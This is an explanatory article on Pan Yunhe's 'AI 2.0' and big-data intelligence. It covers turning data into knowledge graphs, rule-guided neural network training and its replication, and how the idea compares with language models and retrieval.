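# Pan Yunhe's concept of big-data intelligence

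## What did Pan Yunhe mean by AI 2.0 and big-data intelligence?

In 2016, the Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe gave the name AI 2.0 to a new stage of artificial intelligence that he expected to arise from the internet, sensors, very large stores of data and new social demands. Big-data intelligence (大数据智能) is the first of the five research directions he proposed for that stage. It uses software to turn large amounts of data into knowledge, which then guides how machines learn and act. China's government adopted the term in its 2017 national AI plan.

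Pan studied architecture before he turned to computing, and in 1978 he was one of the first five graduate students Zhejiang University admitted to study AI, according to *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (*People's Daily*, 人民日报, 2026). The Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* describes him as a pioneer of intelligent computer-aided design and computer art in China. He was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering from 2006 to 2014. The University of Macau's *Speaker Profile* also lists him as director of the national committee that advises on new-generation AI.

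### Rules, examples and knowledge graphs

Pan's proposal starts from an old division in the field. Symbolic AI works on statements people have written. A specialist supplies facts ("this patient has a fever", "this patient has a stiff neck") and rules ("if a patient has both, consider meningitis"). A program applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Anyone can read the chain of rules behind an answer, but somebody has to write every rule, and the program can't handle cases the rules don't cover.

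In machine learning, an algorithm learns from examples instead of following a rule that people wrote. People might collect ten thousand medical scans, each labelled with the right diagnosis, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs match the diagnoses as closely as possible. In a deep neural network, that function is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and puts each sum through a simple non-linear step, and training adjusts the weights. A large network has billions of weights, and what it has learned is spread across them, so a doctor cannot find a written rule in it to read and dispute.

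A knowledge graph belongs to the symbolic side. It stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a named relation and a second entity. For example, one triple might be (Pan Yunhe, president of, Zhejiang University) and another (Zhejiang University, located in, Hangzhou). A program that follows both links can work out which city Pan ran a university in, although neither triple contains the answer. People can enter triples by hand, or software can extract them from text and databases. Pan's case for AI 2.0 depends heavily on software being able to do this extraction.

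Pan's terms for this division are "data-driven" and "knowledge-guided". He paired the two ideas in 2016, when he proposed AI 2.0, which was meant to join them. In *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017) added that data-driven learning works from the bottom up, from examples to behaviour, while knowledge-guided methods work from the top down.

### The argument from history

Pan made the case at length in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), a five-page article in *Engineering*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Most of it is history and policy, with little technical detail. He argued that two forces drive AI. One is research, and the other is the "information environment", meaning the devices, networks and data that exist at a given time and what society wants from them. He thought the environment was always the stronger force, and that AI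 had failed whenever it did not fit its environment.

He cited three setbacks to support this. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on the state of AI research. According to Pan, Lighthill found work on automata and the central nervous system worthwhile but disappointing, and work on robots so poor that it should stop. Pan commented that AI was then still in its infancy.

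The second setback was Japan's attempt to build a "fifth-generation" computer, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982. The machine was meant to have 1,000 processing units working in parallel, draw inferences from a vast store of information, and eventually listen and speak. After ten years and 850 million dollars, the project had solved none of its key technical problems. Pan concluded that innovation and software should lead AI, with hardware in a supporting role.

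The third case, Cyc, matters most for big-data intelligence. Cyc began in 1984 as an attempt to write down by hand all the common-sense knowledge that people share, in the hope that a machine with this knowledge would reason at a human level. (Pan places the project at Stanford University. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had taught there, but he built Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas.) Cyc took in a great deal of material, and its developers later linked it to outside sources such as DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. In Pan's account, search engines working over the open web had overtaken Cyc by the end of the 1990s, and it had gone into permanent decline. He concluded that experts cannot feasibly supply knowledge on that scale (the English text misprints "experts" as "exports"), and that machines should gain it automatically from their environment.

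Of these cases, Cyc fits the thesis best. It was designed for a world in which knowledge was held by experts, but millions of people then began putting knowledge online. Calling AI immature in 1973 is a comment on the research, and the lesson of the Japanese project is about the balance between software and hardware. Both could be made to fit, since there was little digital text or imagery to learn from in 1973 or 1982, but Pan did not argue this. The general claim about AI's failures therefore rests mostly on Cyc, which is also the example that leads most directly to big-data intelligence.

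By 2016, Pan saw four changes. First, phones, sensors, wearable devices and connected vehicles had added a third "space", cyberspace, to the physical world and human society, and the three now acted on one another. A navigation app, for example, tracks the movement of cars and computes routes that change where they go. Second, demand for AI had shifted from academic curiosity to the practical problems of companies and cities. Third, the field's aim was shifting from simulating a human mind to building systems that combine people, machines and networks. Fourth, data had grown in volume and variety. Pan thought this would also challenge the Turing test, the traditional test of machine intelligence, because the test uses only written symbols.

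### The five directions

Big-data intelligence heads Pan's list. The other four directions are:

- Internet crowd intelligence, which organises large numbers of people online to solve problems together, as in the game EyeWire, where 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.
- Cross-media intelligence, which learns and reasons across text, images, sound and video at once.
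- Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, which pairs people with machines, in surgery for instance, so that the two achieve more than either could alone.
- Autonomous-intelligent systems, which covers unmanned vehicles, aircraft and factory equipment, and which Pan preferred to robots that imitate animals because most of those had failed in use.

The five overlap. For example, a system that reads patients' records and scans and then advises a surgeon would fall under at least three. Pan seems to have meant them as headings for research programmes, and the article ends with suggestions for what China should fund and study.

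### Taking the definition apart

Pan came closest to a one-sentence definition of big-data intelligence in the first of his suggestions for China, where he called for research into big data and "its transformation into usable knowledge, and from knowledge into intelligent behavior". Elsewhere he wrote that deep learning is important but its models are hard to explain and to generalise, so new ways of turning data into knowledge are necessary. He described the intended result as a form of machine learning that combines data with knowledge guidance, which makes it both explainable and more general.

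The first step is to turn data into usable knowledge. Pan called for new forms of "knowledge mining" and for software that makes "knowledge computing" possible, learns on its own and keeps evolving. This applies the lesson of Cyc. If experts cannot fill a knowledge store by hand, programs must extract its contents from data and keep updating them as the world changes.

The second step leads from knowledge to intelligent behaviour, and on this the article has much less. Pan imagined a "computational knowledge engine" that could read, manage and recombine human knowledge in order to make suggestions about production, the use of resources or the environment. Behaviour in that passage means advice to people. Elsewhere it means direct control: he cited software from the AI company DeepMind that adjusted 120 variables in a Google data centre, among them fans, windows and the refrigeration system,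 and improved power efficiency by 15%. (He also credited it with savings of hundreds of billions of dollars, which cannot be right, since Google's entire revenue in 2015 was about 75 billion.)

A hospital example shows how the two steps would connect. Software analyzes a million patient records, finds that a certain drug tends to harm people with a certain kidney disease, and stores the finding as a triple linking the drug to the disease. When a doctor prescribes the drug to such a patient, the system warns the doctor and can show the stored fact as the reason. A neural network trained on the same records might flag the same patient, but it would have no stored fact to show as the reason.

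Pan's third element is fusion across fields. He wanted big-data intelligence to connect data from different areas and support new services between them. The triple format is clearly useful for this, although he did not say so explicitly. Hospital records and air-quality readings have nothing in common as raw files, but a program can join them once both are expressed as statements about named places and dates.

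Pan named intelligent medicine, the intelligent economy and intelligent cities as applications, reflecting where he expected demand. He cited figures showing that more than 330 Chinese cities were then building some form of "intelligent city", in a market worth over 80 billion yuan. The Academy already had an institutional stake, because UNESCO had set up an international centre for engineering knowledge there in 2014.

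### What the definition leaves open

The meaning of Pan's definition depends on the word "knowledge", which he did not define. If it means explicit statements that a person can read, his own examples do not fit. He presented the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a case of big data transformed into knowledge, but what AlphaGo learned is stored in the weights of neural networks. DeepMind's data-centre software also used neural networks to get from sensor readings to control settings, with no readable store of facts in between. If "knowledge" includes whatever a trained network has learned, then ordinary deep learning already turns data into knowledge, and the first half of the definition describes nothing new.

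*Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu et al., 2017), the companion review that Pan wrote with colleagues at Zhejiang University, gives the concept both a narrower and a broader meaning. It describes a move from purely data-driven models to data-driven models with "structured logic rules", and its English text sets the goal of turning big data into "structured knowledge". These phrases suggest knowledge that is written and explicit. But the review also describes the human knowledge to be added as "common priors or implicit intuitions", which would include knowledge that nobody has written down. The Chinese abstract is looser still, replacing the English reference to logic rules with learning that combines data with "knowledge guidance" (知识引导).

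It is also unclear where the knowledge comes from. The lesson of Cyc is that machines must gather it themselves, but Zhuang and colleagues wrote of integrating machine learning with knowledge that humans already have. These ideas are compatible if people supply a few general principles and software extracts the many particular facts. This is probably the most sensible reading of the programme, but Pan's article does not describe this division of labour. It also does not explain who would check the extracted facts, or what happens when one contradicts what an expert believes.

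Pan also proposed no test for big-data intelligence, such as a task on which it should beat conventional machine learning or a measure of how explainable or general a system must be to qualify. This is forgivable in an agenda-setting article from 2016, and a tighter definition might have excluded useful work. But without a test, people can apply the label to a wide range of later systems.

### The papers in order

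The concept runs through a short series of publications, most of them brief.

- December 2016: Pan's article in *Engineering* sets out the historical argument, the five directions and the first account of big-data intelligence.
- January 2017: a special issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, with Pan as editor-in-chief, carries six reviews and five research papers, including the review by Zhuang and colleagues.
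- January 2018: Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, introduces a second collection and connects it to the government's plan of the previous July.
- 2020: Pan (2020), in *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page comment, proposes joining knowledge graphs, "visual knowledge" and deep neural networks in one system.
- December 2021: Yang, Zhuang and Pan (2021), in *Multiple knowledge representation for big data artificial intelligence*, develop that proposal into a framework with applications and case studies.

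The 2020 proposal gives a fuller account of what counts as knowledge, because it includks knowledge that is not verbal. Visual knowledge, in Pan's sense, concerns the shapes, structures and movements of things. Pan traced the idea, which is much older than AI 2.0, to his 1991 claim that many verbal statements come from mental images and cannot be derived from other words. For example, people asked how many windows their house has will usually picture the house and count. In a letter praising Pan that year, quoted in People's Daily, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote that computers could only calculate and were hopelessly stupid, and that Pan had found the way to break through, which was to use thinking in images to make up for what logical inference lacks.

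## How would data become knowledge, and how would knowledge guide learning?

Pan's own articles name few algorithms. The 2017 companion review surveys the methods, most of which other research groups had invented. The Zhejiang researchers who wrote it treated two existing lines of work as halves of one research programme. One was software that extracts facts from text, and the other was neural networks that people steer with rules.

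### From a sentence to a stored fact

Software usually takes three steps to turn a sentence such as "Pan Yunhe was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006" into an entry in a knowledge graph.

Mention detection finds the words that name something. A neural network tags every word in a sentence. It tags "Pan" as the beginning of a person's name, "Yunhe" as the end of that name, "was" as not part of a name, and "Zhejiang" and "University" as the beginning and end of an organisation's name. The network learns from sentences that people have tagged by hand. One widely used English collection has about 15,000 of these sentences for training.

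Entity linking then matches each name to an entry in the knowledge store. The Computer History Museum writes "Yunhe Pan" where most Chinese sources write "Pan Yunhe", and the program should link both to the same entry. It should also keep "Zhejiang University" separate from Zhejiang University of Technology, a different institution in the same city. The program compares the words around the name with what it has stored about each candidate and picks the closest match. If no candidate fits, it can create a new entry.

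In relation extraction, the program takes two linked entities and the sentence they occur in, and picks a relation from a list that includes "president of", "born in" and "no relation". It can then store the result as a triple, such as (Pan Yunhe, president of, Zhejiang University).

That triple has no room for dates, so a program that relied on it would list Pan as the university's current president. The usual remedy is to create an extra entity for the term of office and attach four triples to it, for the person, the post, the start date and the end date.

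### Errors, and who corrects them

Mistakes accumulate because each step works on the output of the one before. If each of three steps were right 90% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, only about 73% of the triples would be right.

How bad this gets depends on the source. Zhuang, Tang and Wu, in *一个知识计算引擎KS-Studio* (KS-Studio, a knowledge computing engine), compare four ways of building a knowledge graph automatically:

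- Systems such as DBpedia and YAGO take their facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles. The quality is high, but updates are slow.
- Reverb and OLLIE work on open web pages, with noun phrases as entities and verb phrases as relations. They collect a great many facts, with a lot of noise.
- NELL and DeepDive start from a small set of categories and relations that people have defined, fill them in, and look for new concepts from there. This suits a particular field.
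- Probase gathered about 2.65 million concepts from the web and used probabilities to arrange them in a hierarchy.

To avoid tagging sentences by hand, developers assume that sentences mentioning two entities with a known relation will tend to express that relation. This assumption causes much of the noise in web extraction. For example, because Pan Yunhe was president of Zhejiang University, the sentence "Pan Yunhe gave a lecture at Zhejiang University" would be labeled as saying that he was its president.

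NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, shows why people remain involved. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in 2010. It processed web pages around the clock and used the facts it had accepted to find more. It once classed internet cookies as baked goods, and because people write about deleting files in the same way as deleting cookies, it then added computer files to the category. The researchers corrected such mistakes by hand, and NELL used the corrections in further learning. An early correction can prevent many later errors, but a person has to notice the original mistake.

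In *大数据知识工程发展现状及展望* (Development and Prospect of Big Data Knowledge Engineering), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Xi'an Jiaotong University identified two limits that correction does not remove. Most extraction methods work from a preset list of types, so they miss new kinds of knowledge. People also usually leave common sense, such as the fact that they need oxygen to breathe, out of what they say and write. This complicates Pan's argument from Cyc, because the common sense that Cyc's staff wrote down is the kind of knowledge that text supplies least directly.

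Developers can now have a large language model do all three steps by giving it written instructions instead of a hand-tagged training set. The process then depends less on a preset list of relations. The results still need checking because these models can produce triples that the text does not support.

### KS-Studio

The Zhejiang group's own engine, KS-Studio, came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project, begun in 2012, to build a national knowledge centre for engineering. Most of the centre's material was unstructured text, images and video, and Zhejiang University proposed KS-Studio in April 2015 to turn it into structured knowledge. KS-Studio is a set of tools and programming interfaces built around the three extraction steps.

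Zhuang, Tang and Wu give mostly medical examples of what KS-Studio does. The software finds the term "simian immunodeficiency virus" in a document, links it to the matching entry in MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, and adds details from the document, such as that the virus is a retrovirus and infects 45 species of African primates. From another text, it extracts the fact that the drug phenobarbital causes movement disorders. It also labels the objects in photographs and writes captions for them, which the authors thought could help customs officers identify foreign plants and animals.

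In KS-Studio, experts add to and correct what the algorithms find. The article does not give the engine's error rate or estimate how much of its output experts could check.

In the one outside comparison reported, a 2016 contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, KS-Studio ranked first overall among 15 teams at recognising and linking entities in English, with the best score on six of eight measures. That result is good evidence for the first two steps, but it does not cover relation extraction. In medicine, the engine handled only two kinds of relation, those between drugs and side effects and those between diseases and symptoms.

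"Turning data into knowledge" covers both extracting facts that are already recorded and discovering new ones, and the three steps do only the first, which is easier. KS-Studio can store the side effects of phenobarbital because somebody had already discovered them and written them down. Finding an unknown side effect in a million patient records calls for statistics and medical judgement as well as extraction.

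### Teaching a network a rule

For the other half of the programme, in which knowledge guides learning, the 2017 review cites *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016). The Carnegie Mellon team wanted a neural network to learn from labelled examples and written rules at the same time.

Their main test was to classify sentences, such as those in film reviews, as positive or negative. Networks have trouble with sentences that contain both kinds of opinion, such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful". In these "A but B" sentences, the clause after "but" usually expresses the overall opinion, so the rule is that the whole sentence should have the same sentiment as B.

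The method uses two versions of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The student is an ordinary neural network that gives each label *y* a probability *p*(*y*) for a sentence. The teacher is the student's output after a correction for the rule:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp\{-C\lambda\,(1-r(y))\}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the label satisfies the rule, λ is the confidence people place in the rule, and *C* sets the strength of all the rules together. A label that satisfies the rule completely keeps its full weight, and other labels lose more weight the more they violate it. The ∝ sign means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Hu and colleagues derived the formula by finding the distribution that best balances closeness to the student's distribution against a penalty for violating the rule.

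For the "but" rule, let *b* be the probability that the network gives to "positive" when it processes clause B alone. Then *r* is (1 + *b*)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − *b*)/2 for "negative". Suppose the network rates the whole sentence 0.4 positive and clause B 0.9 positive. With the paper's settings, *C* = 6 and λ = 1, the calculation is:

| Label | Student | *r* | Multiplier | Product | Teacher |
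|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 0.296 | 0.88 |
| Negative | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.12 |

The rule has turned a mildly negative rating into a clearly positive one. The formula simplifies to multiplying the odds of "positive" by exp(6(*b* − 0.5)), which is about 11 in this example. A clause rated 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged. Even a clause rated 1.0 multiplies them by only about 20, so a sentence that the student rates below about 0.05 stays negative whatever follows the "but".

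The rule also depends on the network it is meant to correct. If the network misjudges clause B and rates it 0.1, the teacher's rating falls to 0.06, so the rule makes the mistake worse. The strength of the correction is also partly a technical choice. Hu and colleagues mention a variant, perhaps more intuitive, in which *r* is *b* or 1 − *b*, which gives 0.99 for the original example.

The student then learns from the labels and the teacher together. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is an average over all training sentences of

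$$(1-\pi)\,\ell(\text{true label},\,p) + \pi\,\ell(q,\,p)$$

where ℓ measures the mismatch between a target and the student's output, and π sets how much the teacher counts. For the usual choice of ℓ, called cross-entropy, this amounts to training on a blended target. With π at 0.5, a sentence labelled positive and rated 0.88 by the teacher gets a target of 0.94. If the label were negative, the target would be 0.44. In the sentiment test π starts near 0, because an untrained student makes a poor teacher, and reaches about 0.64 by the twentieth round.

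The aim is to get the rule into the student's weights, so that a developer could use the student alone, without applying any rule to new sentences.

### Did the student learn it?

Hu and colleagues reported gains on three collections of reviews. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, accuracy rose from 87.2% for the plain network to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. The teacher's gains were smaller on the other two collections, from 81.3% to 81.7% on film reviews and from 84.3% to 85.3% on product reviews. When training used only 5% of the Treebank's labelled sentences, the teacher's lead over the plain network grew to 2.6 points, which fits the idea that rules help most when examples are scarce.

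They also tried the method on mention detection, the first step of extraction. One rule excluded impossible sequences of tags, such as the start of a person's name followed by the middle of an organisation's. Another applied to lists, where if "Juventus" is an organisation, "Barcelona" in the next line probably is too. The combined score for finding and classifying names rose from 89.55 to 91.18 with the teacher, whose output the rules corrected, but only to 89.93 with the student, which worked without them.

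A later re-test found the same pattern in the sentiment results. A network starts training from random weights, which can change its accuracy by several points when the data set is small. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, therefore ran the original code 100 times with different starting weights and averaged the results.

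| Use of the rule | Accuracy reported by Hu and colleagues (%) | Average of 100 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| In training only | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| On the final output only | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.8 |

The total gain fell from 2.1 points to 1.1, and almost all of the remaining gain came from applying the rule to the finished network's output. Training with the teacher added 0.3 points on its own, but almost nothing when the rule was also applied to the output. Applying the rule to the output raised accuracy on the sentences it targets, the 210 or so "A but B" sentences in the test set, from 80% to nearly 90%. That is about 20 more correct sentences, enough to account for the whole improvement.

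Pan wanted knowledge to guide learning, but in this experiment the rule had little effect on what the network learned, though it was useful as a check on answers. The experiment used only one rule and one small network, so it does not show that rules can never guide learning, but it is the review's own example of how they would.

Krishna and colleagues also tried a network with no rule. They gave it word representations from ELMo, a language model trained on a large body of text, and accuracy on "A but B" sentences rose from 79% to 87%. Adding the rule afterwards made no statistically significant difference. The language model had apparently learned most of the pattern from text alone.

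The rule is also sometimes wrong. When nine people rated each sentence, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" came out close to neutral. Applying the rule lowered average accuracy on the sentences where raters agreed most strongly.

### Joining the two halves

A person wrote the "but" rule rather than extracting it from data with software, so the experiment does not connect with the other half of the programme, turning data into knowledge. Pan's definition would require programs to find the rules as well as the facts. Hu and colleagues left deriving rules from data to future work.

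In one method that Zheng and colleagues describe, a program generates candidate rules from a knowledge graph and keeps those that score well against the stored facts. From many triples about people, employers and cities, for example, it might derive the rule that the head of a university usually works in the city where the university is located. Such a rule could in principle go into a teacher like Hu's.

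This is part of a wider programme they call "big data knowledge engineering" (大数据知识工程), which overlaps heavily with Pan's idea. Machines do most of the work of acquiring knowledge, and people assist. The three stages are extracting fragments of knowledge from data, connecting them into a system, and reasoning over that system to solve a problem. The work also has an institutional link to Pan's circle, because the Academy's knowledge centre project, which gave rise to KS-Studio, helped to fund it.

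The applications are more concrete than Pan's. In tax administration, software is meant to turn the text of tax policies into coded rules and calculate what a business owes. In education, the Xi'an group built a "knowledge forest" that records which topics a student must learn before others, such as linear lists before stacks in computer science. They report that a training system based on it has served more than 40,000 people from over 100 countries, though this figure doesn't measure how much those people learned.

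Their medical example, the Chinese knowledge graph CMeKG, gives an idea of how large a graph extraction with human help can produce. It had more than a million triples in January 2019 and 1.56 million that September, covering over 10,000 diseases and 20,000 drugs. Cyc, by comparison, had 3.2 million hand-written assertions. But Zheng and colleagues warn that medical graphs remain incomplete for general practice, and that confidence in decisions based on them is still low.

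### Three kinds of knowledge in one system

Pan's own attempt to join data and knowledge was multiple knowledge representation, which he proposed in 2020. He compared its three parts to kinds of human memory, using a cat as the example. A knowledge graph, like memory for meanings, stores the fact that cats and tigers belong to the same family. Visual knowledge, like memory for scenes, stores the cat's three-dimensional shape, how its body fits together and how it moves. A deep neural network, like perception, stores the patterns that separate pictures of cats from other pictures.

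Pan, then, counts the weights of a neural network as knowledge, although he describes them as hard to interpret. The new element of his proposal must be the links between its parts.

In Pan's account, software reconstructs a three-dimensional cat from photographs taken at different angles. It then moves the model into new poses and projects it back into flat images, which serve as extra training examples for a network. The knowledge graph extends this method to other animals. For example, tigers are in the same family as cats, so software can modify the cat model into a tiger and train a network to recognise tigers from few or no photographs.

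The scheme is clever, and generating training images from three-dimensional models is practical. Its use of the knowledge graph is weaker, because animals in the same family don't always have similar shapes. Cats and tigers look alike, but badgers and otters also share a family, and turning a model of one into the other would take far more than a small adjustment. The graph can help find candidates with similar shapes, but the similarity has to be confirmed some other way.

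Yang and colleagues expected the 2021 version of the framework to make deep learning easier to explain and better at generalising, and each representation to make up for the others' weaknesses. Their abstract reports no measurements of these benefits. The journal published the paper as a "Perspective", and Yang and colleagues list their contributions as developing the idea, surveying material, discussing it and writing the paper. They don't mention experiments in that list, so the case studies are probably illustrations of how the parts could work together. A test would have to compare the combined system with a plain network on the same task, for instance by counting how many real tiger photographs each needs.

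## Why was it presented as different from conventional machine learning, and has the difference held?

Pan and his co-authors wanted to add explicit knowledge to machine learning. They expected networks that learn from data alone to stay opaque and narrow without it. Their account of these weaknesses was fair for 2017, but their remedy has a mixed record. The systems that became general did so mainly by learning from far more data, and developers then added explicit knowledge for particular tasks.

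### The case against learning from data alone

The argument starts from three weaknesses of deep learning. It is hard to tell why a deep network gave its answer. A network that does well on one hospital's scans may fail on scans from another hospital's machine. Training also requires many labelled examples. Explicit knowledge seems to help with all three, because people can read rules, and a single rule can cover cases missing from the examples and replace many examples. On this view, the next stage of AI should combine learning with knowledge.

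Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018), including Pan, added in *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities) that deep learning lacks logical inference, can't express cause and effect, adapts badly to changing conditions and is easy to attack. They wrote that knowledge-guided methods reason well but are hard to extend, and that methods that learn by trial and error can explore unfamiliar territory but depend on how they search it. They therefore called for one theory to cover knowledge, data and feedback.

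Pan's argument is weakest where it moves from diagnosis to remedy. The networks of 2017 may have generalised poorly because they had no explicit knowledge, or because they were small and had learned from narrow sets of labelled examples. Pan's conclusion depends on the first explanation, but he and his co-authors offered no experiment to distinguish between the two.

Explicit knowledge also helps less with identifying causes than the argument suggests. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *数据科学与计算智能* (Data Science and Computing Intelligence), describe a study of 1.6 million medical records that linked Parkinson's disease to the appendix. Researchers then searched patients' genes, surroundings and habits for a common factor that might lead to prevention, but the results were disappointing. Software could store the link between the appendix and the disease as a triple that a doctor could read,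 but it would still be a correlation.

### Three promised shifts

Zhuang and colleagues turned the argument into a forecast. They expected AI to change in three ways:

- from shallow computation to "deep neural reasoning", in which a network works through a problem using stored information;
- from data alone to data combined with logic rules or other knowledge;
- from systems built for one task to more general ones that learn from experience.

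An example of deep neural reasoning in the 2018 review is the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. The memory holds numbers, which nobody has to write as facts or rules. Only the change from data alone to data with knowledge requires explicit knowledge, so AI could become better at reasoning and more general without it, which is roughly what happened.

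### Others with the same idea

The best-known parallel in China is the "third-generation AI" of Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* (Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence), described a first generation driven by knowledge and a second driven by data. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, and would be explainable and robust. This is very close to Pan's position, though Zhang put more weight on robustness, for instance against images altered slightly to fool a network.

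Researchers elsewhere call the combination neuro-symbolic AI, and it is decades older than AI 2.0. In *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) took biologists' rules for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene copying begins. They translated the rules into the connections and starting weights of a neural network, then trained it on examples. Tested on 106 DNA sequences, their network made 4 errors and an ordinary one made 8. The set is tiny, but the result supports the claim that written knowledge can make up for scarce examples.

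Pan's programme did differ from conventional machine learning, but others had already proposed the same difference. His own contribution was mostly in scale and organisation. He wanted software to collect the knowledge from very large stores of data, and a national research programme to build that software.

### AlphaGo as a test case

Pan's example of big data turned into knowledge was AlphaGo, which first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. But a month after Pan's article, he and his co-authors wrote in the companion review that people can hardly learn from AlphaGo because it doesn't explain its moves.

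AlphaGo became a more awkward example when its successor learned without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and a network with random weights. At each turn, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations, which produced better choices than the network could make alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which improved the next round of searching. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

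The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, which made it better at predicting human experts' moves but worse at winning.

Wu, Yang and colleagues pointed out that Go is well suited to learning without human examples because its possibilities form a closed set, its rules are complete and its constraints are few, whereas decisions about industrial policy or network security involve missing information. AlphaGo Zero also relied on some explicit knowledge, since people had supplied the rules of Go and designed the search.

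But their example of progress with missing information, the poker program Libratus, is better evidence for search and self-play than for mining knowledge from data. Libratus worked out its basic strategy from the rules of poker by playing against itself, without using human games.

People have also learned from such systems. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and found candidates by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. They kept a candidate if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it seemed new compared with human games.

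Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice, but the experiment weakens the 2017 complaint. It also did not use the 2017 remedy, because the grandmasters learned from positions and moves without anyone writing the concepts down as rules.

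### Sutton's objection and the language models

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), made the best-known argument for the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding into AI systems, which helps for a while and then holds the systems back. In his account, methods that use more computing power eventually overtake these systems because computing keeps getting cheaper. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

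Sutton, like Pan, rejected writing knowledge into machines by hand. But Pan wanted machines to collect knowledge and store it in a form people can use, while Sutton wanted them to discover what they need, in whatever form works. The main question between them is whether a system needs an explicit store of knowledge to become general.

Language models are the largest test of that question so far, and their results support Sutton's view. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and much of the complaint about labelled data no longer applies. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at the AI company OpenAI showed that GPT-3, which was built without a knowledge graph, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions,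 with no further training.

Many experts did not expect this to go much further. In December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the benefits of big data were gradually fading, and warned against relying on more data and parameters. They looked to brain-inspired computing, evolution, simulations of complex systems and cooperation between people and machines, rather than to knowledge graphs. Larger models trained on more text then became far more capable. In 2016, Pan had thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. That forecast runs to 2076, but it already looks much too cautious.

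In Pan's defense, language models depend on human knowledge far more than AlphaGo Zero did, because the text they learn from is largely knowledge that people wrote down, including Wikipedia. But they learned from that text without converting it into an explicit store of knowledge.

*Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey for which Pan was a corresponding author, concedes part of the point and calls language models revolutionary. According to the Chinese version of its discussion of problem-solving, hand-designed reasoning programs usually held a limited number of rules and could struggle with harder scientific problems. Some researchers therefore turned to large neural networks, which can store and use more knowledge. Some of these networks look up what they need in a database at each step, and others produce a whole solution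 from what they learned in training.

### Looking facts up

Wu and colleagues still think that language models need explicit knowledge, because a model stores knowledge implicitly across a vast number of parameters. Its information goes out of date, its output includes fabrications, it handles structured data poorly, and people cannot inspect the reasons for its output. At one point they describe language models as often "devoid of practical, real-world knowledge", which contradicts their own account of implicit storage. The more careful Chinese text says that the models may lack some of the knowledge that a practical task requires.

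The most common remedy is retrieval. Software represents each passage in a collection of documents as a list of numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it to numbers too, finds the best-matching passages, and adds them to the model's input. An editor can then correct a fact by changing a document, without retraining the model. Retraining also carries risks. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning a model on many facts that were new to it made it generalise less well.

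A large model could match a system that retrieved documents on popular trivia, but not on the more varied questions people look up. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly from its parameters alone, while an earlier, much smaller system with retrieval answered 68.0%. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google queries, the retrieval system led by 44.5% to 29.9%.

A knowledge graph can also supply the facts. In one method that Wu and colleagues describe, a model learns to propose a path of relations, software follows that path through the graph, and the model answers from what the software finds. For example, to find the city where Pan ran a university, the model would propose "president of" followed by "located in". A reader can check each link in the path, so the method provides the kind of explanation Pan wanted.

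Explicit knowledge has returned, but often as unstructured documents. Ordinary retrieval works on the text as people wrote it and skips the step that Pan put first, turning data into structured knowledge, because the language model can interpret the raw text when a question arrives.

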